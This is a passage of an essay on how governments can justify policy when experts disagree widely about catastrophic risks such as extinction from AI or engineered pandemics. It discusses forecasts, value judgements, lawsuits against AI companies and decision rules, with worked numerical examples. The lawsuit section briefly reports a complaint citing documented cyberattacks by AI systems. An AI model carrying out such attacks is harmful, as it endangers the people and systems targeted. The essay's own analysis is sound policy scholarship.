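Alexander also thinks that citing an expert's probability can be a good reason. Someone who says that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gives a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from AI is referring to arguments Bengio has published, just as someone who says "climatologists believe in global warming" is referring to their papers. This works well for global warming, because climatologists largely agree, but less well for AI, where a minister who cites one expert's 20% will soon hear about another expert's 0.1%.

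Alexander also thinks a probability doesn't have to show how much its holder knows, because anyone who cares can ask. That is reasonable in conversation, but a government has to ask. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser on why two forecasts with the same number can justify different policies, depending on how good the evidence is and how widely reasonable opinion varies. Estimates of extinction through AI rest on weak evidence, and reasonable people disagree widely about them.

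Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that stating numbers makes reasoning easier to challenge. People make claims about the future whether or not they use probabilities, and a word like "negligible" is harder to check than a number. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction through AI at one in a million. He also gives a 1% chance to an AI cyberattack that shuts down the power grid, and says that such an attack would raise his estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These numbers are incoherent, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate. If he had said only that extinction was "very unlikely" and that an attack would worry him, nobody could have found the mistake.

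Hickman also denies that a missing reference class makes forecasts useless to governments. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion, when some commentators were still writing that it wouldn't happen. The forecast was useful, but forecasters had more evidence to work with, because Russia had already seized Ukrainian territory in 2014 and was visibly massing troops. A government could also prepare for the invasion without taking away anyone's freedom.

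These replies show that a probability can be meaningful, useful and open to criticism, but not that it gives Ana a reason to accept a ban, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that lawmakers also need to know how much a law would reduce the risk. An astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect it. AI development without safety work is much harder to imagine, because companies try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. If Ana's estimate of the risk from AI is low because she expects strict laws, it would be a mistake to cite it as a reason not to pass them.

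### Uncertainty cuts both ways

Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. Yet they claim both in their essay. They also recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. Englander agreed but added that the policies should also help on balance if the risk is high.

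Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipate this objection by arguing that the burden of evidence falls more heavily on people who call for restrictions. Those people rely on high estimates, so they have to defend them against the suspicion that they are inflated, as well as against other objections. If someone proposed a restrictive policy because the risk was low, low estimates would need the same scrutiny.

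This is a good reason for a government not to ban something merely because it can't rule out disaster. But it doesn't support the claim that restrictions would increase the risk, which is also a prediction about the future of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor leave the argument for that claim to a later essay. A government that kept AI development unrestricted because of that prediction would also be relying on a belief that reasonable people can reject.

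Englander's addition makes the recommendation much harder to act on. Cheap measures such as better accident reporting may be worthwhile at any level of risk, but they may be far too weak if the risk is 10%. A moratorium might be sensible at 10% but wasteful at 0.001%. The next section considers rules for choosing between such policies.

### People exposed to the risk

A presumption in favour of liberty protects virologists from Ben's ban, but it doesn't obviously protect Ben from the danger their research may create. If the research goes ahead, he is exposed to that danger without having been asked for his consent. He could demand that the virologists justify exposing him to it by showing, with reasons he can't reasonably reject, that the risk is no higher than 0.1%.

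One answer is that public justification applies to coercion, and a government that permits research isn't coercing anyone. But the government also enforces the permission. If Ben blocks the laboratory's entrance, the police will remove him. *Public Justification* also notes that some theorists extend the idea to structural coercion, which might include a danger that no one can escape by moving away.

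If both demands are fair, a strict test gives no answer, because Ana can reject the reasons for the ban and Ben can reject the reasons for allowing the research. The government still has to either ban the research or allow it.

People can't each have a veto over activities that expose them to risk, or anyone could stop an activity by sincerely fearing it. But societies do restrict activities without being certain that they will cause harm. Laws against drunk driving restrict many people who would have got home without hurting anyone, because accident records show that drunk driving endangers others. A workable approach would be to require people who want a restriction to show a credible danger by common standards of evidence, and to require those who create the danger to show what they have done to reduce it. Neither side would have to prove a particular probability. This approach is close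 to accessibility, and it gives Ben a better chance of getting his law than Narayanan and Kapoor's first step does.

### Value judgements inside the estimates

So far, Ana and Ben have disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is. People can also report different probabilities because they disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that unstated moral assumptions often enter estimates of existential risk in this way.

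They trace many of these assumptions to what they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines total utilitarianism, on which the best future is the one with the most total well-being; the hope that technology will produce beings with better lives than ours; and strong longtermism, which gives great priority to the far future. One of Bostrom's definitions of existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. A billion years of peaceful, sustainable life without much new technology would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

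Suppose two researchers agree that there is a 1% chance of extinction this century and a 9% chance of permanent technological stagnation. One counts both outcomes and reports an existential risk of 10%, while the other counts only extinction and reports 1%. They differ only about which futures are bad. Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which seems more neutral but still requires somebody to decide what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp point out that journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, although he means something broader.

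Values have an even larger effect when analysts multiply a probability by the number of lives at stake. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten million. If analysts count only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the policy saves 800 lives on average. If they count the 10¹⁶ people who might live in future, which Cremer and Kemp cite as a low estimate, it saves a billion. A legislator who sees only the second result might mistake it for a scientific finding, when most of its size comes from a moral view that many citizens don't share. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and only some of those are total utilitarians.

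Some estimates avoid this problem. The surveys and tournaments in earlier sections often asked about extinction or a stated number of deaths, and the answers still differed by large factors. Cremer and Kemp accept that extinction is easier to define and recommend studying its probability separately from the ethics of which futures are worth having.

Cremer and Kemp also worry about what governments might do in response to a high estimate. The Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, allowed the government to detain some migrants indefinitely without prosecution. The threat of extinction could justify much more. Bostrom has described a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones so that the authorities can stop anyone building a weapon capable of destroying civilisation. Cremer and Kemp think such measures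 could create the kind of tyranny that researchers on existential risk want to prevent.

Their remedy is democratic deliberation, for example in citizens' assemblies that would have to approve policies on existential risk. They argue that the people who will bear a risk should help decide whether to take it, and that diverse groups often solve problems better than groups of similar experts. They also argue that voters are unlikely to approve a plan that sacrifices many of them for the sake of possible people in the distant future.

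The argument from consent is strong for the moral part of the question. An assembly can decide how much freedom people should give up to avoid a 1% risk, and Ana might accept the result because she had an equal say, even if she voted against it. The argument is weaker for the probability, because an assembly that hears the same experts may share their errors. Foreigners and future generations also face the risk but have no vote.

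Cremer and Kemp distrust the estimates about as much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, but draw nearly the opposite conclusion about policy. They criticise other researchers for neglecting bans and moratoria on dangerous technology, and cite the 1976 convention against the military use of weather modification as an example of successful restraint. The two pairs seem to differ mainly because Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to justify restricting AI, while Cremer and Kemp want the people affected to decide whether anyone may impose the risk.

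### Officials, campaigners and courts

A stated probability can't justify a policy unless people also agree on how much risk is too much, because a number that one official finds reassuring could lead another to call for a ban. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% and called this a techno-optimist view. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they would reserve that label for estimates about a thousand times lower.

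Campaigners have often avoided numbers. In May 2023, more than a thousand technology leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the statement, but they prefer its bluntness to what they regard as the false precision of numerical estimates.

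The signatures have since been used as evidence against some of the people who signed. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* cites the statement, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed. It also quotes his 2015 remark that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but concedes that he was probably joking.

In a much larger case, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The complaint cites documented cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' acknowledgements that their technology might one day destroy humanity.

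The groups are using two kinds of reason. The cyberattacks are direct evidence of harm, which a sceptic about extinction can also examine. The full title of the plaintiffs' announcement, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction. The companies' warnings are indirect evidence, and they have special force against the companies themselves, because a company whose leaders have publicly warned of extinction can hardly say that only unreasonable people believe in the danger. Philosophers call this reasoning by conjecture, which means arguing from beliefs that the other person holds.

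But executives who warn that AI is dangerous haven't thereby agreed to stop building it. They can also believe that the danger would be greater if less careful rivals built it first. Some may exaggerate how powerful their products are in order to attract investors, which would make their warnings weaker evidence of the risk. An order to stop would also affect millions of customers who might have benefited from new models and who never said that AI could destroy humanity.

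## Choosing policy when reasons support only a range

A government that has to decide about virus research can't wait until Ana and Ben agree. Suppose it concludes that the available reasons rule out probabilities below 0.1% and above 10% but don't favour any number in between. Decision theorists represent this with a set of priors instead of a single number. The set contains every probability assignment that the accepted reasons allow. The government then needs a rule for choosing between policies when the better policy depends on which prior it uses.

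### Convincing others and resisting persuasion

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) calls a choice objectively rational if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince her that it is wrong.

They compare convincing someone to having a proof. The proof can start from facts that everybody accepts, such as a statistical analysis of shared data, and can use logic, mathematics and the axioms of decision theory. For many pairs of options, there is no proof for preferring either one, so objectively rational preferences are incomplete. People still have to choose, so their subjective preferences cover every pair. Those subjective preferences are rational as long as nobody can derive an inconsistency from them.

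Gilboa and colleagues remark that "intersubjective" would be more precise than "objective", because their definition concerns what people can be convinced of and makes no reference to truth. If everyone shared a false assumption, choices that followed from it would still count as objectively rational. They also say that which axioms people find convincing is an empirical question, and that the answer may depend on culture or personality.

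Given their axioms, each kind of rationality corresponds to a rule. Let C be the set of priors. Option *f* is objectively at least as good as option *g* if:

expected utility of *f* ≥ expected utility of *g*, under every prior in C

This is the unanimity rule, which the economist Truman Bewley developed. Option *f* is subjectively at least as good as *g* if:

lowest expected utility of *f* in C ≥ lowest expected utility of *g* in C

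This is the worst-case rule, also called maxmin. The "worst case" is the least favourable probability in the set, not the worst possible outcome. A government that applies this rule to Ana and Ben's range treats the chance of catastrophe as 10%, not as certain.

### A measure that costs 1 or 20

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000, in whatever units the government uses, and a safety measure would cut its probability by a tenth. If the probability is *p*, the measure prevents an expected loss of 10,000 × *p*/10, or 1,000*p*. That comes to 1 on Ana's estimate and 100 on Ben's.

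| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss without the measure | With the measure, at a cost of 1 | With the measure, at a cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 29 |
| 2% | 200 | 181 | 200 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 901 | 920 |

If the measure costs 1, it breaks even at a probability of 0.1% and is worthwhile at any higher probability. It is therefore justified throughout the range, and Ana and Ben can both support it without settling their disagreement. If it costs 20, it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 2%, so the unanimity rule does not determine whether to adopt it. Under the worst-case rule, the government adopts it because the highest expected loss is 1,000 without the measure and 920 with it.

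More generally, the unanimity rule supports this measure at any cost up to 1 and rejects it at any cost of 100 or more. It does not settle the choice between those limits, so a hundredfold disagreement about the probability leaves a hundredfold range of costs in dispute. In this example, a government that follows the worst-case rule makes exactly the choices Ben would make alone, including those in the disputed range.

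### What Consistency and Caution add

Two further axioms connect the rules. Consistency means that any objectively rational choice is also subjectively rational. A minister who can prove that the measure costing 1 is at least as good as doing nothing can't prefer to do nothing.

Gilboa and colleagues show that, in their model, Consistency only requires the minister to keep the same values and draw her priors from the set. She can use the whole range, part of it, or a single number, so Ana and Ben both satisfy it. A coherent person can still violate it. For example, someone who uses a probability of 50% would adopt the measure at a cost of 150, although it isn't worth that much under any prior in the set.

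Caution means not preferring an uncertain option to one whose result doesn't depend on the disputed question, unless the uncertain option is provably at least as good. Suppose the government could remove the risk for 900. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 10 on Ana's estimate and 1,000 on Ben's, so nobody can prove that it is at least as good as paying. A cautious government is therefore willing to pay 900, which is 90 times the expected loss on Ana's estimate.

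Together, the two axioms imply that the worst-case rule and the unanimity rule use the same set of priors. Gilboa and colleagues regard Caution as much more demanding than Consistency, and accept that many people find the resulting rule extreme. A chooser who drops Caution can complete her preferences with a smaller set of priors or with just one. Ana can do this and refuse to pay 20 for the measure without making any mistake that Ben could point out. So the worst-case argument gives her a reason to accept the measure only if she already shares the cautious attitude.

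### When the precaution is itself dangerous

Now suppose the measure is a programme to collect dangerous viruses from wild animals so that researchers can prepare vaccines. It still costs 20 and cuts the original risk by a tenth, but a collector might become infected and start the pandemic the programme is meant to prevent. Reasonable estimates of this extra risk run from 0.001% to 1%.

The highest probability of catastrophe with the programme is now 9% plus 1%, or 10%, if we ignore the small chance that both happen. Adding the programme's cost gives a worst-case loss of 1,020, compared with 1,000 for doing nothing, so a government using the worst-case rule would now reject the programme. It would do so whenever the highest reasonable estimate of the extra risk was above 0.8%. If experts could agree that the extra risk was no more than 0.5%, the worst-case loss with the programme would be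 970 and the government would go ahead.

Many risky technologies have this structure, because the precautions against them carry risks too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that a government which tries to take precautions against everything will forbid every step, including doing nothing. This is a good objection to a principle that bans any action with a possible catastrophic result. It doesn't apply to the worst-case rule, because comparing two worst cases always produces an answer. But in the example the answer depends on whether a speculative side effect has a probability of at most 0.7% or at most 0.9%, and people who disagree by a factor of a hundred about the main risk are unlikely to agree on which bound is right.

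### Predicting, ranking and coordinating

Governments don't always need to know which side of a threshold a probability lies on. Rowe and Beard distinguish three purposes for estimating catastrophic risk, each requiring a different degree of precision.

Prediction is the most demanding use of a probability estimate, for example to compare the costs and benefits of a measure or to set an insurance premium. Deciding whether to adopt the measure costing 20 requires an estimate good enough to tell whether the probability is above 2%.

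Ranking risks to set priorities requires less agreement about probabilities. Ana's 0.1% for engineered pandemics is a hundred times the highest published asteroid figure in an earlier section, one in 100,000 per century, so she and Ben can agree that pandemics are the more probable catastrophe. People can sometimes agree on a ranking even when the ranges of their estimates for the two risks overlap. If Ana gives 0.5% to nuclear war and Ben gives 20%, both rank it above an engineered pandemic, even though Ben's 10% for a pandemic is higher than Ana's figure for nuclear war. But ranking risks by probability doesn't settle which policies to put first, because the smaller risk may be much cheaper to reduce.

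Coordination is often the least demanding use of an estimate. People who want to work together may only need a figure they can all accept for now, and Rowe and Beard suggest that an agreed upper or lower bound can be enough, even an extreme one. For example, an agreed lower bound of 0.1% justifies the measure costing 1, while an agreed upper bound of 10% shows that the measure isn't worth 100.

Martin Hellman, for example, estimated the risk of nuclear war at about 1% a year, which implies a 63% chance over a century. But in a 2011 article he used 10% per century, which Rowe and Beard explain as a lower bound chosen so that countries could more easily coordinate around it. This strategy works only with people who accept the bound. Someone who thinks, like McGeorge Bundy, that a crisis as serious as the one over Cuba has a one in a hundred chance of ending in war would estimate the risk at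 about 1.5% per century.

Rowe and Beard warn that bounds can also mislead officials, who tend to replace a range with its midpoint, or to ignore a risk because a wide range suggests that nobody knows much about it. Barrett and colleagues' estimates for inadvertent nuclear war went as high as 7% a year, and Rowe and Beard conclude instead that a risk that could be so high deserves more attention than one known to be low. This is right when evidence supports the upper end. It is less convincing when the upper end is high only because no evidence excludes it, since by that reasoning any threat could deserve more attention just because little is known about it.

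### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, has to report findings that vary widely in quality. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave IPCC authors two separate scales. One of these, the likelihood scale, expresses probabilities in words.

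| Probability | Term |
|---|---|
| At least 99% | Virtually certain |
| At least 90% | Very likely |
| At least 66% | Likely |
| Between 33% and 66% | About as likely as not |
| At most 33% | Unlikely |
| At most 10% | Very unlikely |
| At most 1% | Exceptionally unlikely |

The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and describes the grounds for a finding. Authors judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement is low, medium or high, then combine the two judgements. Mastrandrea and colleagues say that confidence is not a probability, and they tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. Stating confidence separately distinguishes the two coins in Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler's example, one tossed 1,000 times and the other unfamiliar, even though both are given a probability of 50%.

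The precision of a finding should depend on the evidence and agreement behind it. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report only that. If they know the direction of an effect or its order of magnitude, they should report it, with a level of confidence where they can. If they can determine the probability of an event, they should give it, and their confidence in it should be high or very high. Evidence on engineered pandemics is limited and agreement is low, so an author who followed this advice wouldn't publish a probability of 0.1%, 10% or an average of the two.

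Under the guidance, authors should also rate an effect separately from its cause. Virologists might be very confident that a virus would spread worldwide if it escaped, but have little idea how likely it is to escape. A government could use the shared finding about spread to decide which viruses need the strictest containment. Each key finding should also come with a "traceable account" of the evidence and agreement behind it, which amounts to the weak version of the shared-reasons requirement.

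The likelihood scale is too coarse for most catastrophic risks. Ana's 0.1% and Ben's 10% both count as "very unlikely", so the two could agree on that description and still want budgets that differ by a factor of a hundred. The lowest category includes everything from 1% down to zero. Mastrandrea and colleagues, however, prefer a numerical range or a full distribution when there is enough information for one.

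Readers may also struggle to combine the scales. Rowe and Beard quote the IPCC's 2013 finding that 1983 to 2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere, with medium confidence. The reader learns that the probability is at least 66% and has middling support, but not how much to discount it. *Confident, likely, or both* mentions criticism that authors applied the scheme inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. The IPCC still kept the approach for its Sixth Assessment Report. Rowe and Beard recommend confidence ratings for existential risks as well. With these, a minister would at least know that an estimate for asteroids has better support than one for AI, even if the two numbers were the same.

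### Agreement that depends on contradictory beliefs

People who disagree about a probability can look for a policy that each of their estimates supports. But sometimes everyone supports a policy *because* they disagree. One arrangement Pareto dominates another if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Economists usually treat this as a strong argument for the dominant arrangement, but Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler argue in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014) that it is weaker when people hold different beliefs.

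In one of their examples, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one-third. Each stakes a dollar. Ann takes both dollars if the price is above $100, and Bill takes them otherwise, so each expects to end up with $1.33. But there are only two dollars, so at least one of them must be wrong. No single probability would lead both to expect a gain.

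In another example, Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose her $1 million investment if it failed. She gives it a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry gives it only a 30% chance but is willing to put up the $1 million in return for half the profit. He would accept this deal at any probability of success above about 17%, and so would Agnes, so they can make the deal without resolving their disagreement.

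The no-betting criterion separates these cases. It accepts a change if everyone affected prefers it and there is at least one belief they could all share under which they would all still prefer it. Gilboa and colleagues argue that agreement on a conclusion is more compelling when people could also agree on the reasoning behind it.

Governments can make bets of this kind without noticing. Suppose one ministry agrees, for a fee of 50, to cover the loss of 10,000 from any catastrophe caused by another ministry's laboratories. The ministry that receives the fee puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and expects to pay out 10. The ministry that pays the fee puts the chance at 10% and expects to avoid losses of 1,000. Both expect to gain, although the agreement makes nobody safer. If both ministries care only about their expected costs, they could not both expect to gain if they used the same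 probability, so the agreement fails the test. The loan that Ana and Ben considered as a bet on extinction fails for the same reason. If a loss of 10,000 would ruin one ministry but not the other, however, the agreement could be real insurance and might pass.

The rule on air filters from the previous section meets the criterion, because Ana and Ben would both want it if they agreed that laboratory infections and pandemics are both substantial dangers. The criterion is a useful addition to Gaus and Vallier's view of public justification. The agreement between the two ministries could satisfy that view even though the ministries' reasons contradict each other.

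The single belief that the criterion requires doesn't have to belong to anyone involved or lie between their beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues defend this by arguing that once we know some people are wrong, we can't rule out that all of them are. But they acknowledge that if analysts add a far-fetched possibility in which a policy brings everyone eternal bliss, a belief that gives this possibility enough weight would justify the policy. People therefore have to agree on which possibilities to consider before they can apply the criterion.

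Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, propose a stricter test, in which everyone must prefer the change whichever person's belief is used. Barry's investment also passes this test, because both partners find it attractive at 30% and at 90%. *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* (2021) loosens the original criterion for people who use sets of priors, by accepting changes that a shared set could justify under the worst-case rule.

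These tests apply only to changes that everyone affected wants, so they can't help when Ana supports a law and Ben opposes it. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler designed their test with financial markets in mind and are cautious about applying it to policy. They find it most persuasive for institutions that manage other people's money. That reasoning extends fairly naturally to governments, which also take risks on behalf of people who didn't choose those risks.

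### Who decides which priors count

Under the rules for sets of priors, people who disagree about the probability would disagree instead about the limits of the set. Suppose a government faced an AI risk with the same loss of 10,000, could cut the risk by a tenth, and took its set from the named and group estimates tabulated for Carlsmith's argument. The lowest overall estimate was Thorstad's 0.00002% and the highest was Kokotajlo's 65%. Under the unanimity rule, Thorstad's estimate alone would limit the government to measures costing at most 0.0002, while under the worst-case rule, Kokotajlo's alone would justify spending up to 650.

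If the government dropped the highest and lowest estimates, the range would run from Garfinkel's 0.4% to Lifland's 30%, and the disputed costs would run from 4 to 300. The ratio between the top and bottom of the range would fall from more than three million to 75. But the government would need a reason to drop those two estimates. Some priors fail standards that nearly everyone accepts, such as coherence or openness to evidence, but neither Thorstad's nor Kokotajlo's obviously does.

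Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues admit that what counts as hard evidence "is ultimately a subjective matter", and compare it to choosing a significance level in statistics. Scientists manage with a conventional level that nobody can prove correct. A government could also adopt a convention, such as ignoring the highest tenth and the lowest tenth of estimates. It should choose the convention before seeing the estimates, since Cooke's rational consensus depends on an agreed method, and Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors to agree on a balanced process in advance. People can accept the convention as fair, but it gives them no reason to think the excluded estimates are wrong.

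A convention also reduces the incentive to exaggerate. Under the worst-case rule, someone who wants the government to spend 300 on the measure only has to persuade it that 30% is a reasonable estimate. If the government ignores the most extreme estimates, one person's inflated number has less effect, though a large enough group could still change which estimates are ignored.

### Evidence that moves a range without narrowing it

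A set of priors may stay wide however much evidence arrives. If Ana and Ben weigh the evidence in the same way, the ratio between their odds never changes. If the set includes every probability above zero, it will still do so after any finite amount of evidence, because some prior in the set is low enough to produce any updated probability, however small.

As a real example, Rowe and Beard noted in 2018 that, despite a century of research, scientists hadn't ruled out that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 6 degrees. Such ranges can narrow, as this one did when the IPCC judged in its 2021 report that a figure between 2 and 5 degrees was very likely. But climate scientists could draw on measurements, ancient climates and physical theory, and there is much less to go on for engineered pandemics.

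A decision becomes clear once the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, even if the range is no narrower. The table shows how moving the range would affect the decision on the measure costing 20, which is worthwhile if the probability is above 2%.

| Shared likelihood ratio | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Is the measure worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 0.1% | 10% | Disputed |
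| 10 | 1% | 53% | Disputed |
| 25 | 2.4% | 74% | Yes, throughout the range |
| 1/10 | 0.01% | 1.1% | No, throughout the range |

In the third row, Ana's and Ben's probabilities are much further apart in percentage points than at the start, yet both now support the measure. This agreement on policy is the best reply to the worry about wide sets, but it requires evidence strong enough to move the whole range across the threshold, and people must agree on how strong that evidence is. Here the reassuring evidence can be weaker than the alarming evidence, because a likelihood ratio of about 1/5.4 would bring Ben below 2%, while bringing Ana above 2% takes a ratio of about 20.

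A government might therefore wait for more evidence, and official guidance for American regulators once listed deferral as an option. Sunstein (2024) points out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that delay has costs too, and that the lack of information that makes delay attractive also makes those costs hard to calculate.

### Limits on precaution

Sunstein's title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. When probabilities are unknown but fall within known limits, Sunstein calls the uncertainty bounded and recommends breakeven analysis, which uses the same reasoning as the unanimity rule without the mathematics. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it even if they can't say which figure is more likely.

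It doesn't help when a technology is worth $900 million but might cause a catastrophe to which nobody can assign even a range of probabilities. Some people then turn to maximin, which in Sunstein's sense means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is cruder than the worst-case rule for sets of priors because it ignores probability. In the earlier example, a catastrophe could still happen with the safety measure in place, so the worst outcome is a loss of 10,001 with the measure and 10,000 without it. Strict maximin would therefore reject the measure, even though both Ana and Ben accept it.

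Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) calls the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", but describes four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst case is bad enough, given its probability, that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits may also favour eliminating it, so regulators don't need a special rule. In another, very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. In the remaining one, nobody can assign probabilities.

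For that last case, Rawls proposed three conditions under which it makes sense to focus on the worst outcome. The chooser has little or no idea of the probabilities, cares very little about gains above the minimum she is sure of, and could hardly accept the worst results of the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to the precautionary principle and added that the threat must be realistic. In his example, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Few people who had no information about the probabilities would risk being shot for an extra $50.

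The condition about gains limits precaution the most. Researchers lose little by giving up an experiment on a dangerous virus if it would teach them very little. Anyone who expects AI to cure diseases has more to lose from a general halt to AI development, which might prevent what Sunstein calls "miracles", the mirror image of worst cases. His 2024 essay lists three circumstances that should make regulators hesitate to eliminate a worst case: doing so would be very costly or risky, would remove large benefits, or would create uncertain risks of its own.

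In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) supports precautions against catastrophic worst cases, partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected losses are. He adds that politicians may delay without justification when the costs are immediate and the benefits are far in the future. These are reasons to correct a bias towards doing too little, and someone who rejects every worst-case rule could accept them.

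### Options that hold up across the range

Another response to the problems of worst-case rules is to look for a policy that does reasonably well whichever prior is right. In robust decision-making, analysts test each option against many possible futures, find out where it performs badly, and look for options that avoid serious failures. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage IPCC authors to provide information that supports decisions of this kind.

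Suppose the government can choose among four policies on virus research. One measure of a policy's robustness is its maximum regret, which is the most it could fall short of the best available policy.

| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Total expected loss at 0.1% | Total expected loss at 10% | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | None | 10 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Accident reporting | 1 | 10% | 10 | 901 | 401 |
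| Strict containment | 30 | 50% | 35 | 530 | 30 |
| Ban | 400 | 90% | 401 | 500 | 391 |

The worst-case rule selects the ban, because its highest loss is 500, compared with 530 for strict containment. Choosing the ban over strict containment would reduce the loss by 30 on Ben's estimate but increase it by 366 on Ana's. Strict containment is never more than 30 worse than the best policy. Ben gives up only 30 by accepting it instead of a ban, and Ana gives up only 25 by accepting it instead of doing nothing, so both can accept it at little loss without moving towards the other's probability.

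This also partly answers Englander's worry that policies acceptable at every level of risk will be too weak if the risk is high. The unanimity rule would favour accident reporting over doing nothing, but reporting removes only a tenth of the risk. The government can remove half the risk if it accepts a small loss on Ana's estimate.

However, a robust option may not exist. If strict containment were impossible, the government would have to choose between policies that each have a maximum regret of at least 391. The result also depends on the limits of the range. If the range extended to 50%, strict containment could fall short by 1,630, and the ban would have the lowest maximum regret. Ana could then fairly ask what justifies counting 50% as a reasonable estimate.
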